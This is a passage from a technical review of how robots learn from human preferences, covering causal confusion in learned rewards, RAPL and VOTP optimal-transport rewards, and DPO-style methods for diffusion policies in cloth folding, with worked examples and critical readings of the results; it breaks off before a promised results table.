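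The user has to wait while the robot computes the best question. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generate questions in batches, ten at a time in their experiments, and remove near-duplicates within each batch. The robot then needs more answers but less time per question. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) seek richer answers by also asking the user about the features behind her choice. In simulation, this taught the robot faster than comparisons alone. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) start with demonstrations to narrow down the possible rewards, then use comparisons to refine the result.

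Like feature matching, methods that rely on a fixed list of features can't learn a preference about anything missing from the list, however well the robot chooses its questions.

### Fitting the answers for the wrong reason

A neural network can learn its own features, so nobody has to list them, but it may learn the wrong ones. In one such error, called causal confusion, the model relies on something that only correlates with what matters. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied how this happens in learned rewards. Their simulated tasks included moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch.

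Tien and colleagues took a policy trained on the true reward and mixed in random actions to produce attempts of varying quality. A program compared every pair of 324 attempts by their true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons free of human error. The reward model's inputs were positions, forces and joint angles instead of images, and they included everything needed to compute the true reward. After fitting the model, they trained a new policy on the learned reward and counted its successes.

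| Task | Correct on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models predicted nearly all the unseen comparisons correctly, but most of the policies trained with these models failed. The failing policies received higher learned rewards than the successful ones, so poor policy training wasn't the cause.

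In the feeding task, nearly all recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. If position is measured in centimetres from the mouth, with negative numbers behind it, the spoon might start at +30. The true reward falls as the distance from 0 grows. The learned reward mostly gave higher scores to lower numbers, which gives the same ranking between +30 and 0 but scores a spoon at −20, behind the person's head, above one at the mouth. The unseen comparisons contained too few such positions to reveal the error, but reinforcement learning moved the spoon straight there. In Reacher, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm spun at great speed.

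Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to the full set raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but more comparisons hardly helped with itch scratching. Larger networks did not reliably improve results, although all the networks were tiny by current standards. Adding errors to the answers made the policies much worse even when accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. That accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how the robot will behave, even though it is the obvious figure for a developer to check.

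Another test reversed the false-grasp problem by hiding from the reward model something that had influenced the preferences. When the reward model had no information about the food on the spoon, only 4.0% of feeding attempts succeeded, compared with 97.3% when it had all the relevant information. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the reward model, not the policy, needed this information.

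Christiano and colleagues had obtained good results on Reacher with far fewer comparisons, which they collected throughout training. That may explain part of the difference, but when Tien and colleagues also added comparisons of the newest behaviour over 50 rounds, their policies remained poor. Collecting new comparisons during training may therefore be necessary but not sufficient. Adding a penalty for departing from the behaviour in the original data made the results even worse, though Tien and colleagues tested only one version of the penalty.

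Changing the reward model's input worked better. Removing the irrelevant joint angles and speeds drastically improved the results on Reacher, as did directly indicating in the input for itch scratching whether a scratch had taken place. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem in reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter, much as Basu and colleagues do. This is feasible when the input is a list of named quantities, but a camera image has no separate entry for "handle" or "joint speed" that a user could select or a developer could delete.

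## Teaching the robot which visual features matter: the RAPL experiments

A reward model that works from camera images needs many answers from the user, because it has to learn both what a cup's handle looks like and that she wants the robot to hold it. Tian and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 rankings for a single task on a real robot arm, which is more time than most users would give up for every chore. Assuming an eight-hour day, each ranking took roughly two and a half minutes, much of it presumably spent running the robot.

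Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL) tries to reduce the number of preference questions people must answer. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *What Matters to You?* and tested it in simulation, and largely the same group tried it on a real robot arm a year later. Christiano and colleagues used every answer to train an entire network that maps observations to rewards. RAPL uses the answers only to adjust the image encoder, the network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (the visual representation). A fixed formula then computes the reward by comparing a video of the robot with a video of behaviour the user likes.

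### What an aligned representation is

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that many failures in robot learning come from a mismatch between what a person attends to in a task and what the robot's representation contains. A person carrying a mug tracks a few things, such as its tilt and its distance from her belongings. As with a fixed list of features, the reward can't depend on anything missing from the robot's representation. In their example, a cleaning robot's representation includes the amount of dust collected but not whether the robot has put dust on the floor, so the robot earns the most reward by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again. If the representation includes irrelevant details, the reward may come to depend on them, as it did on arm speed in the experiments of Tien and colleagues.

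They define the alignment between the two representations as

−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(φ_R).

Here φ_H and φ_R are the person's and the robot's representations of the same scene, and the sum runs over possible scenes. F is a linear conversion, which can only weight the robot's numbers and add them up. The first term is close to zero if F turns the robot's numbers into the person's. The second term penalises long lists of numbers, which leave more room for irrelevant details, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

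Bobu and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers using this definition and concluded that better alignment always requires more human effort. Developers can avoid asking users by training the encoder on a substitute task, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, but they then have to guess which task will make the encoder capture what users care about. The review's conclusion rests on few measurements, because hardly anyone had measured alignment directly. In one study, features that people taught the robot one at a time had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

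Nobody can compute a robot's alignment with a real user from this formula, because φ_H is in the user's head. RAPL replaces the formula with a test that needs only the user's rankings.

### Ranking three videos

Take three videos i, j and k of the same task, and let d be the distance between two videos after an encoder φ has processed them. The triplet (i, j, k) belongs to the encoder's set of triplets if

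d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k)),

which means that j is closer to i than k is. The user's own representation defines a set of triplets in the same way. The robot's encoder is aligned with her to the extent that the two sets agree. The numbers in the two representations don't have to match, as long as they put the same videos close together.

The user can't judge every possible triplet, so RAPL uses a sample. For each one, she watches the three videos and ranks them from best to worst. RAPL uses the best video as the anchor i, the second-best as j, and the worst as k, because the second-best is closer to the best in her ranking than the worst is.

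Two videos are therefore "close" when they are similarly good, even if they look different. Suppose the robot picks up the bag of chips by the edge in videos A and B and squeezes the middle in video C. Video A was filmed in the evening with the bag on the far side of the table, while B and C have the same light and bag position. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs might well put B and C together. The ranking puts A and B together instead, and training has to change the encoder until it matches the ranking.

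A ranking of three videos carries up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. The 20 rankings that Tian and colleagues later used for each task on the real arm therefore contain at most 52 bits. With so little information, the method can only work if the encoder already distinguishes most of the features that matter before the user ranks anything, so that the rankings only have to select among them.

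The rankings also restrict what the encoder can learn. In principle, an encoder could satisfy all the triplets by reducing every picture to one number for how good it looks. This would be enough to train the robot on this task, but the encoder would not represent "held by the handle" and "held upright" separately. Bobu and colleagues want representations that robots can reuse for other tasks, where the same features may matter in different proportions.

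### The distance between two videos

To measure the distance d, RAPL uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. If each video has T frames, every frame gets a weight of 1/T. A transport plan μ specifies how much of the weight of each frame in the first video goes to each frame in the second, and it has to use up all the weight on both sides. Moving weight between two frames has a cost c, for example the cosine distance between their representations, which is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The distance between the videos is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

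d(i, j) = min_μ Σₜ Σₛ c(φ(iₜ), φ(jₛ)) μₜₛ

where t counts the frames of video i and s those of video j. Finding the exact minimum is slow, so in practice a computer uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which quickly finds a slightly more spread-out plan.

Suppose there are three videos, each with only two frames, one of the arm approaching the bag and one of the grasp. In the anchor video, which the user likes best, the arm grasps the bag by its edge. She also likes the second video but dislikes the third, in which the arm squeezes the middle of the bag.

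| Cost of matching | Liked, approach | Liked, grasp | Disliked, approach | Disliked, grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, approach | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Anchor, grasp | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each frame has a weight of 0.5. For the liked video, the plan with the lowest total matches approach with approach and grasp with grasp, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. For the disliked video, the lowest total is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8.

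The Bradley-Terry model, with the negative distance as the score, then gives the probability that the user considers the liked video closer to the anchor:

P = exp(−0.1) / (exp(−0.1) + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 0.67.

(The 2024 paper prints the distance with a minus sign, but this formula only makes sense if a larger distance means a worse match.) Training adjusts the encoder to maximize the sum of these probabilities over all the user's triplets. In the example, it would bring the two edge grasps closer together and move the squeezed bag further away. Lighting that varies at random between videos doesn't help predict her rankings, so with enough triplets, representing it doesn't increase the sum. With only a few triplets, lighting may match the rankings by chance.

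The transport cost does not depend on the order of the frames. A video played backwards has zero distance from the original, because every frame still has a perfect match. An arm moving at half speed also passes through the same positions in the same proportions. RAPL is therefore better suited to preferences visible in single frames, such as where the gripper holds a bag, than to preferences about speed or the order of steps.

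### A reward for every frame

The same calculation provides the reward. A computer finds the cheapest plan between the robot's video and a video o⁺ of behaviour the user prefers, and each frame of the robot's video receives

r(oₜ) = −Σₛ c(φ(oₜ), φ(o⁺ₛ)) μₜₛ.

If the robot's video were the disliked one in the example, the approach would receive −0.35 and the grasp −0.45, which add up to −0.8, the negative of the distance. Each frame of the liked video would receive −0.05. Because every frame has its own reward, the rewards can show which part of a rollout went wrong, even though the user ranked only whole videos. The computer can calculate these rewards only after the rollout ends, because the plan matches complete videos.

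This is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, with features that are learned instead of specified by hand. Robotics researchers had used transport rewards before, and according to Tian and colleagues, some trained the encoder by behaviour cloning. That requires a record of the robot's actions as well as the images, while RAPL needs only videos.

However, it needs at least one video of the preferred behaviour. In the simulations, the computer had 10 expert demonstrations and compared each rollout with the one that gave the lowest transport cost. Such a video could also come from the set the user has ranked, unless the robot got it wrong every time, for example by always squeezing the bag in the middle.

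### Results in simulation

The first tests used a simple two-dimensional simulation. One task was the earlier example of pushing objects to a goal while keeping them out of one zone. In the other, the user wanted two objects pushed together instead of one at a time. A program acted as the user and ranked 150 triplets of videos according to a hidden reward. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task with a high hidden reward. Tian and colleagues started with an encoder trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only its last layer, which outputs 32 numbers. Robots trained on the resulting reward succeeded in about 80% of runs on the avoidance task and about 60% on the grouping task, roughly as often as robots trained on the hidden reward itself.

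The researchers compared RAPL with a reward that measures only task progress. This reward uses temporal cycle consistency, which trains an encoder to match frames showing the same stage of a task in different demonstrations. Going from a frame in one video to the closest frame in a second video, and then back to the closest frame in the first, should lead to the original frame. The distance between the encodings of the current image and a goal image then indicates how much of the task is left. The encoder was trained on 500 demonstrations, without any user preference judgements. When the robot pushed only one object to the goal, the scene looked more like the goal image and the reward rose, even though the user wanted both objects to move together.

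A progress reward works well if progress is all the user cares about. When Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference, RAPL and the progress reward reached comparable success rates. RAPL used 150 rankings, while the other method needed 500 demonstrations.

The difference was much larger in a more realistic simulation, in which a Franka robot arm had to push two objects together across a table. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, again similar to training on the hidden reward, while none of the alternatives did much better than 10%. Several of those alternatives used the same transport formula with a different encoder, such as one trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, or R3M, which was trained on first-person videos of people. The formula evidently needed an encoder that represented what the user cared about.

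Directly predicting the reward from images also failed in this simulation, although it had done fairly well in the two-dimensional one and used the same 150 triplets. With 300 rankings, it improved only slightly. In heat maps, the directly trained network responded strongly to the robot arm and the background, whereas the RAPL encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal area, which may explain the failure. Heat maps are a rough guide to what a network uses, but these are consistent with the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues found.

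In a harder version of the task, the table also held four cubes, and the user wanted the robot to move only the two rectangular blocks. The objects varied in colour, which didn't matter to her. RAPL still succeeded in about 65% of runs, while the alternatives again succeeded in little more than 10%.

Tian and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the hidden reward on 100 videos, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rewards put the moments of a video in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. RAPL averaged 0.59 on the grouping task and 0.61 with the cubes, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for direct prediction. None of the other encoders exceeded 0.19. A correlation of 0.6 is only moderate, so a robot can apparently learn the preferred behaviour from a reward that often ranks individual moments wrongly.

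The success rate on the grouping task fell gradually with fewer rankings, from about 70% with 150 triplets to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

The reward also transferred to a different-looking robot. Tian and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of the Franka arm, then used it to train a Kuka arm. The Kuka arm did about as well as with the hidden reward, while the alternatives barely got above zero. The transfer was imperfect, as the learned reward's correlation with the hidden reward fell to 0.47. In the two-dimensional simulation, switching from a short robot to a longer one raised success at grouping from about 60% to about 80%, because a longer robot can hold two objects together more easily. A manufacturer could therefore keep using users' rankings when a new model replaces the old one.

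All these results depend on conditions that wouldn't hold in a household. The simulated user ranked videos by a fixed formula, so fatigue or a change of mind never affected the rankings. The policies received exact positions and distances, known as privileged state, instead of camera images. Tian and colleagues chose this setup to make sure that any differences came from the reward, but it means the simulations tested a visual reward without testing a visuomotor policy.

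The choice of videos also helped. Tian and colleagues selected them so that good, middling and bad behaviour were about equally common, which they could do because they knew the hidden reward. If a real robot squeezed the bag nine times out of ten, all three videos in most triplets would show the same mistake.

### Twenty rankings on a real arm

For the tests on a real Franka arm, Tian and colleagues used diffusion policies that take images from a camera on the wrist and another that films the scene from outside. The user had preferences about three tasks:

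- Cup: pick it up by the handle without touching the inside, so that the water stays clean.
- Fork: hold it by the handle, not the tines, and place it gently in a bowl instead of dropping it.
- Bag of chips: hold it by the edges.

For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy on 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing it. They ran this policy, asked the user for 20 rankings of the resulting videos, and trained the encoder on those rankings. Training the arm by trial and error was impractical, and a soft bag is hard to simulate accurately, so they used the RAPL reward to produce 200 synthetic rankings of further rollouts and trained the policy directly on these with DPO.

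They then tested each policy in 15 random arrangements of the objects. For each arrangement, the robot drew 100 plans from the policy, sorted them into four groups of similar movements and carried out the most likely one. The user graded the result as good or bad. The table gives the share of good results and the number of rankings people supplied for each method.

| Source of the rankings used for training | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag |
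|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| People | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transport reward, progress-only encoder | – | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transport reward, R3M encoder | – | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Transport reward, hidden-parts encoder | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

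Averaged over the three tasks, the policies trained with RAPL and with human labels both score 0.67, and the reference policy scores 0.27. The claim that RAPL needs five times less human feedback is based on this result. However, the RAPL policy was trained on 200 synthetic rankings and the other on only 100 human ones. A policy trained on 200 human rankings might have scored higher than both.

With 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials. RAPL's lead over human labels on the cup and the bag therefore means little, and its deficit of two to four trials on the fork isn't conclusive either. The fork may really be harder, because the user wanted both a grip on the handle and a gentle release, and gentleness is hard to see in single frames. RAPL's improvement over the reference policy is much more solid, with about 30 good results out of 45 compared with 12. Direct prediction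 with 60 rankings got 22 or 23, so RAPL's advantage over it could be chance, although RAPL used a third as many rankings.

The bag of chips example motivated the work, but it is the weakest evidence that the user's rankings were necessary, because the progress-only encoder scored 0.6 on it, the same as human labels.

Carrying out only the most likely kind of plan also magnifies small changes in the policy. In the earlier cup example, 60% of the robot's plans go for the rim and 40% for the handle. A robot that always chose the more common kind would use the rim every time, but would switch entirely to the handle if training changed the split to 45% and 55%. A score of 0.8 on the cup therefore doesn't show that the policy has nearly stopped producing the disliked grasp. A robot that carried out a single plan drawn at random from the policy might still use that grasp often.

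The synthetic rankings add no information about the user beyond her 20 answers and the pretrained encoder. They come from applying the learned reward to more rollouts, so they can repeat any mistakes in it. When direct prediction supplied the rankings after learning from the same 20 answers, the fork score fell from 0.2 to 0.1. Synthetic rankings also save the user's time more than the robot's, because the arm still has to produce the rollouts to be ranked. If she needs two and a half minutes for each ranking, 20 of them take about 50 minutes per task, which is much less than a day but still a long time to spend teaching one way of picking up a cup.

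### VOTP: comparing videos with a frozen encoder

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of answers further, to between 5 and 10 in their main tests. Their method, VOTP, also produces synthetic preference labels by optimal transport, but it leaves the encoder unchanged. The encoder is a video model trained on a large collection of clips of everyday human activities. It turns a whole clip into one list of numbers, so it can represent movement as well as single pictures.

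RAPL matches frames between two videos, while VOTP matches whole clips that a person has judged with clips that nobody has judged. Suppose she preferred clip A to clip B, and the computer has to label a new pair, X and Y. It finds the cheapest transport plan between the two pairs, which might distribute the weight like this:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, rejected | 0.1 | 0.4 |

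The support for X is the product of the weights that match A with X and B with Y, minus the product for the opposite matching: 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. Dividing this by the maximum possible value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives X a score of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With several labelled pairs, VOTP adds up the support from all of them. It keeps the new label only if the score is far enough from zero, with a threshold of 0.35 to 0.45 in the simulated arm tasks. VOTP then trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the labels.

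X and Y must each receive half the weight, so even if both are poor attempts, they can't both match the rejected clip completely. The plan therefore ranks them by which is relatively closer to the preferred clip. That may be why VOTP did better than simpler rules that gave each new pair the label of the most similar clips.

Luu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer, using ten labels computed from the true reward. The policies learned entirely from recorded data and succeeded in 67.6% of attempts on average, compared with 71.0% for policies trained on the true reward and 31.0% for policies whose reward model was trained on only the ten labels.

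The 31.0% is a misleading baseline. In an appendix, Luu and colleagues report that a reward of zero everywhere, which leaves the policy to imitate the recorded data, gave an average success rate of 51.4% over the four tasks. Ten labels alone were therefore worse than no reward. Measured against the zero-reward result, VOTP added about 16 of the 20 percentage points that a perfect reward would have provided, which is still a good result for ten labels.

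The synthetic labels agreed with the true reward 93% to 97% of the time on three of the arm tasks, but only 67% of the time when the robot had to sweep a puck into a hole. Success on the arm tasks hardly changed when answers from four people outside robotics replaced the computed answers.

The team also tried VOTP on a real Sawyer arm with policies that use camera images. The arm lifted a banana in 80% of attempts with five human labels and opened a drawer in 70% with ten. Behaviour cloning achieved 20% and 40% on these tasks, and a reward model trained on the human labels alone achieved 50% on both. Each figure comes from only ten attempts.

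These experiments measured whether the robot completed the task, not whether it did so the way someone wanted. About half the recorded attempts on the real arm had failed, so the labels could help just by separating successes from failures. In a June 2026 article for a Korean business newspaper, Koo quotes the team's leader, Chang D. Yoo, as saying he expects the method to serve any physical AI system that must learn people's intentions and satisfaction, but the published tests don't yet measure that satisfaction.

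A frozen encoder could be a serious obstacle there. It may produce almost the same list of numbers for two clips of the same arm lifting the same bag of chips, once by the edge and once by the middle. The transport plan would then spread the weight evenly, the score would be close to zero and VOTP would discard the pair. More labels from the user wouldn't help, because her answers never change the encoder. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the video model can carry over into the reward, and they suggest that better encoders would help with precise manipulation. RAPL can at least use her rankings to make the representations of the two grasps more distinct, if the encoder's earlier layers register the difference.

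## Training the policy directly on preferences: cloth folding with diffusion policies

Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to turn a learned reward into behaviour without trial and error on the real arm. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed DPO for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* because fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it was complicated and often unstable. DPO is harder to apply to diffusion policies, which don't supply the probabilities it needs.

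### From a reward to a loss on the policy

DPO starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward without straying far from the reference policy. Written out, training should maximise

E[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ is a rollout and r(τ) its reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) over the new policy's own rollouts. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and β sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximises this expression is

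π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. So the best policy keeps the reference policy's habits but multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows with its reward.

The cup policy grips the rim 60% of the time and the handle 40%. If a handle grasp earns a reward of 1 and a rim grasp 0, then with β = 1 the weights are 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09 for the handle and 0.6 for the rim, so the new policy uses the handle 64% of the time. With β = 0.25, it uses the handle 97% of the time. If the reference policy had used the handle only 1% of the time, β = 0.25 would raise that to only 36%, and a grasp it never used would still have zero probability. The formula also helps predict how a policy will fail when its reward is wrong.

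Nobody knows r, but Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for it:

r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + β log Z.

A rollout's reward is therefore, up to a constant, how much more likely the best policy makes it than the reference policy did. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for two rollouts that start from the same situation, so it cancels. If w is the preferred rollout and l the rejected one, the predicted probability of the user's answer is

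P(w over l) = σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training minimises −log P over all the pairs. The reward has dropped out, and only the policy is left to adjust.

Before training, the two policies are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of the preferred rollout to +0.5 and lowers that of the rejected one to −0.5. The preferred rollout is then about 1.65 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 0.61 times as likely. With β = 1, P is σ(1), about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the two rollouts one point apart.

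Log-ratios of −1 and −2 would also give 0.73, even though both rollouts would have become less likely. The loss can fall while the behaviour the user likes becomes less common, as long as the behaviour she dislikes declines faster. The lost probability goes to behaviour that nobody has judged. In generated text, such behaviour might be an odd phrase, but it could leave a robot arm in a position from which it can't recover.

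### A substitute for the likelihood

A language model computes a probability for each next word, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. In a diffusion policy, a great many sequences of partly denoised actions can lead from noise to the same final action, so the probability of that action is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues describe this sum as the main obstacle to using DPO with diffusion models in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024).

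Diffusion-DPO, a version for image generators, replaces the probability with the error that diffusion models already learn to reduce. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning in *Diffusion-RPO*. Each cleaning step draws from a bell curve whose centre depends on the noise that the network predicts, so the log-probability of a recorded step falls as the squared prediction error grows. For a robot, the computer adds noise ε to a recorded action sequence, as in ordinary training, and has both the reference network and the new one predict it. The log-ratio then becomes

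‖ε − ε_ref‖² − ‖ε − ε_new‖²

where ε_ref and ε_new are the two predictions, and β absorbs the constants. (The cloth-folding paper prints the two errors the other way round, but a smaller error has to count as a higher probability.)

Suppose the reference network has an error of 0.50 on each of two recorded folds. The new network has an error of 0.40 on the preferred fold and 0.65 on the rejected one, so the substitutes for the log-ratios are +0.10 and −0.15. With β = 4, their difference of 0.25 again gives a probability of 0.73.

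According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Diffusion-DPO replaces the ideal loss with an upper bound, then approximates that bound with ordinary diffusion errors. This approximation lets it work on any recording, including one where a person steered the arms, so the policy doesn't need to have produced either of the two folds.

### Three ways to fold each garment

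*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, by Moletta, Welle and Kragic of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tests DPO and several related methods on two small robot arms. The policies receive images from an overhead camera and wrist cameras. The trousers task needs one arm, while the T-shirt and sleeves tasks need both.

The researchers chose the preferences themselves. They defined three folding sequences for each garment, which made nine tasks, and used each sequence in three roles in turn. When the first was the preferred fold, the second supplied examples of what the user didn't want, and the third supplied 100 demonstrations for training the reference policy. The experiment therefore tests whether a robot can switch to a fold that somebody has specified exactly.

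For each task, the new policy learned from 60 preferred and 60 rejected demonstrations. The fold shown in each demonstration determined its label, and nobody compared two attempts by the robot. Operators recorded 40 of the 60 preferred demonstrations in advance. They collected the other 20 by letting the partly trained policy run and taking over the controls, which gave examples of the awkward situations the policy ends up in. A demonstration lasted about 25 seconds, so 60 of them take about 25 minutes, not counting the time to lay out the garment again. That is a lot to ask of a user at home. However, she might not have to record the rejected examples if the manufacturer already had recordings of other folds.

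The methods differ in the data they can use:

- DPO needs pairs. In the original version, both members of a pair answer the same prompt, and this is why Z cancels. Two demonstrations of folding trousers never start with the cloth in exactly the same shape, so for the robot the cancellation is only approximate.
- Relative preference optimisation (RPO) needs preferred and rejected examples, but nobody has to match them. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced it for language models, with answers to related but different prompts. It compares every preferred example in a training batch with every rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that look alike.
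- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of "good" or "bad" on each example. A batch can even consist entirely of one kind.

In the cloth experiments, RPO weights each pair in proportion to exp(−d/0.15), where d is the cosine distance between the encoded camera images. If one rejected example is 0.1 from a preferred one and another is 0.4 away, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. The policy therefore learns mostly from moments when the garments look similar but the arms should move differently.

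KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For each example it computes

v = β (‖ε − ε_ref‖² − ‖ε − ε_new‖²) − Q

and training maximises σ(v) for good examples and σ(−v) for bad ones. The reference point Q estimates how far the new policy has moved from the old one overall. As *KTO* (2024) explains, a model that raises the score of good examples bluntly also raises this term and makes no progress, so it has to learn what in particular makes them good.

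Moletta and colleagues add their own method, RKO, which combines KTO's single labels with RPO's emphasis on good and bad examples that resemble each other.

### What the rejected folds added

The researchers ran each policy ten times per task. Each correct pick or placement earned part of a point, and a complete sequence scored 1. For comparison, plain fine-tuning trained an ordinary diffusion policy to imitate the 60 preferred demonstrations. The table gives average scores over the three folds of each garment, and the last column averages all nine tasks.

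| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

RKO scored higher than plain fine-tuning on all nine tasks, while KTO scored lower on one, RPO on two and DPO on four. DPO also scored slightly lower on average, so Moletta and colleagues overstate its performance when they conclude that preference methods consistently beat plain fine-tuning.

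Scores varied so much between runs that results from a single task are weak evidence. On the third way of folding trousers, for instance, RKO averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Over all nine tasks, its lead of 0.13 over plain fine-tuning is about 2.7 times the standard error, so it is probably real, while its lead of 0.03 over KTO could easily be chance. The researchers' statistical test counted a run as successful if it scored at least 0.75. It gave RKO an 87% probability of beating plain fine-tuning on trousers and a 70% probability on sleeves, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

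They also varied the number of preferred demonstrations from 20 to 95 on one trousers task and one sleeves task. RKO usually outperformed plain fine-tuning, but with 20 demonstrations of the trousers fold it did worst of all the methods, so a user who wanted to give only a few examples would have been better off with plain imitation on that task.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the rejected folds, because the methods started from different policies. The preference methods started from the reference policy, which had already learned from 100 demonstrations with the same garment, while plain fine-tuning started from a policy for a different folding task. A fairer comparison would also have included the reference policy fine-tuned on the preferred demonstrations alone. The better starting policy can't fully explain the gain, though, because DPO also started from it and didn't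 improve overall.

As in LIBERO-PeRM, the scores also reflect both how well a policy follows the user's preference and how skillfully it acts. Most failures occurred when the arms or the cloth reached a state unlike anything in the training data, often because a gripper was at a slightly wrong angle. The results therefore show that some of these methods fold better in the requested manner, but they do not show how often each policy reverted to a fold the user had rejected.

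### When the labels are wrong

The labels in the cloth experiments contained no mistakes because each demonstration showed a known fold, but a user's own judgements would contain some. The Bradley-Terry model allows for indecision between two similar rollouts, but it assigns almost no probability to a wrong answer about two very different ones, so such an answer causes a large DPO update.

Suppose the policy already favours the better rollout in a pair, and the number inside σ is 4. A correct label produces an update proportional to 1 − σ(4), about 0.018, while a wrong label produces one proportional to 0.982 in the opposite direction. One wrong label therefore outweighs about 55 correct labels on pairs like this.

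Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) try to limit this damage with *RoDiF*, a variant of DPO for diffusion policies. They first remove the need for a substitute likelihood by treating denoising and acting as one decision process. In the usual description, the robot's state is what it observes and its action is the movement it makes. In theirs, the state also includes the initial noise, and the action is the entire chain of cleaning steps that ends in the movement. The probability of the chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which is a bell curve that a computer can evaluate:

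π(chain | state) = p(first step) × p(second step) × … × p(last step).

Summing the log-ratios of the denoising steps gives the quantity DPO needs without approximating it from noised recordings. The method requires every intermediate step, which a computer can store while the robot acts but a human demonstration doesn't contain. It would therefore be better suited to users who judge the robot's own attempts than to users who show it how to fold.

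The user would judge whole rollouts, but the formula compares single actions. Vatsa and colleagues therefore assume that each action in the preferred rollout is likely to be better than the action at the same moment in the rejected one. This assumption is crude because, even when the only difference that matters between two rollouts is the final grasp, training also rewards and penalizes meaningless differences in how the arm approached the cup.

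To handle wrong labels, RoDiF counts the comparisons in which a candidate policy ranks the pair as the user did. If one of ten labels is wrong, requiring agreement on all ten would rule out the right policy. RoDiF instead requires agreement on a share of 1 − γ, where γ is a cautious estimate of the proportion of wrong labels. With γ = 0.3, agreement on seven comparisons is enough, and training can ignore the three that fit worst.

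In practice, each vote is a number between 0 and 1, computed with σ, so that training can improve it gradually. This also gives a wrong label no more influence than a correct one, because the vote's slope is the same in both cases, about 0.018 for the pair in the example. KTO's curve flattens at both ends in the same way.

### RoDiF at each level of corruption

Vatsa and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks whose reference policies could behave in several ways. They chose one way as preferred, such as passing obstacles on the left or stacking red, blue and green blocks in that order. A program supplied the labels and then reversed a random share of them. The table shows the percentage of the time that the robot behaved in the preferred way.

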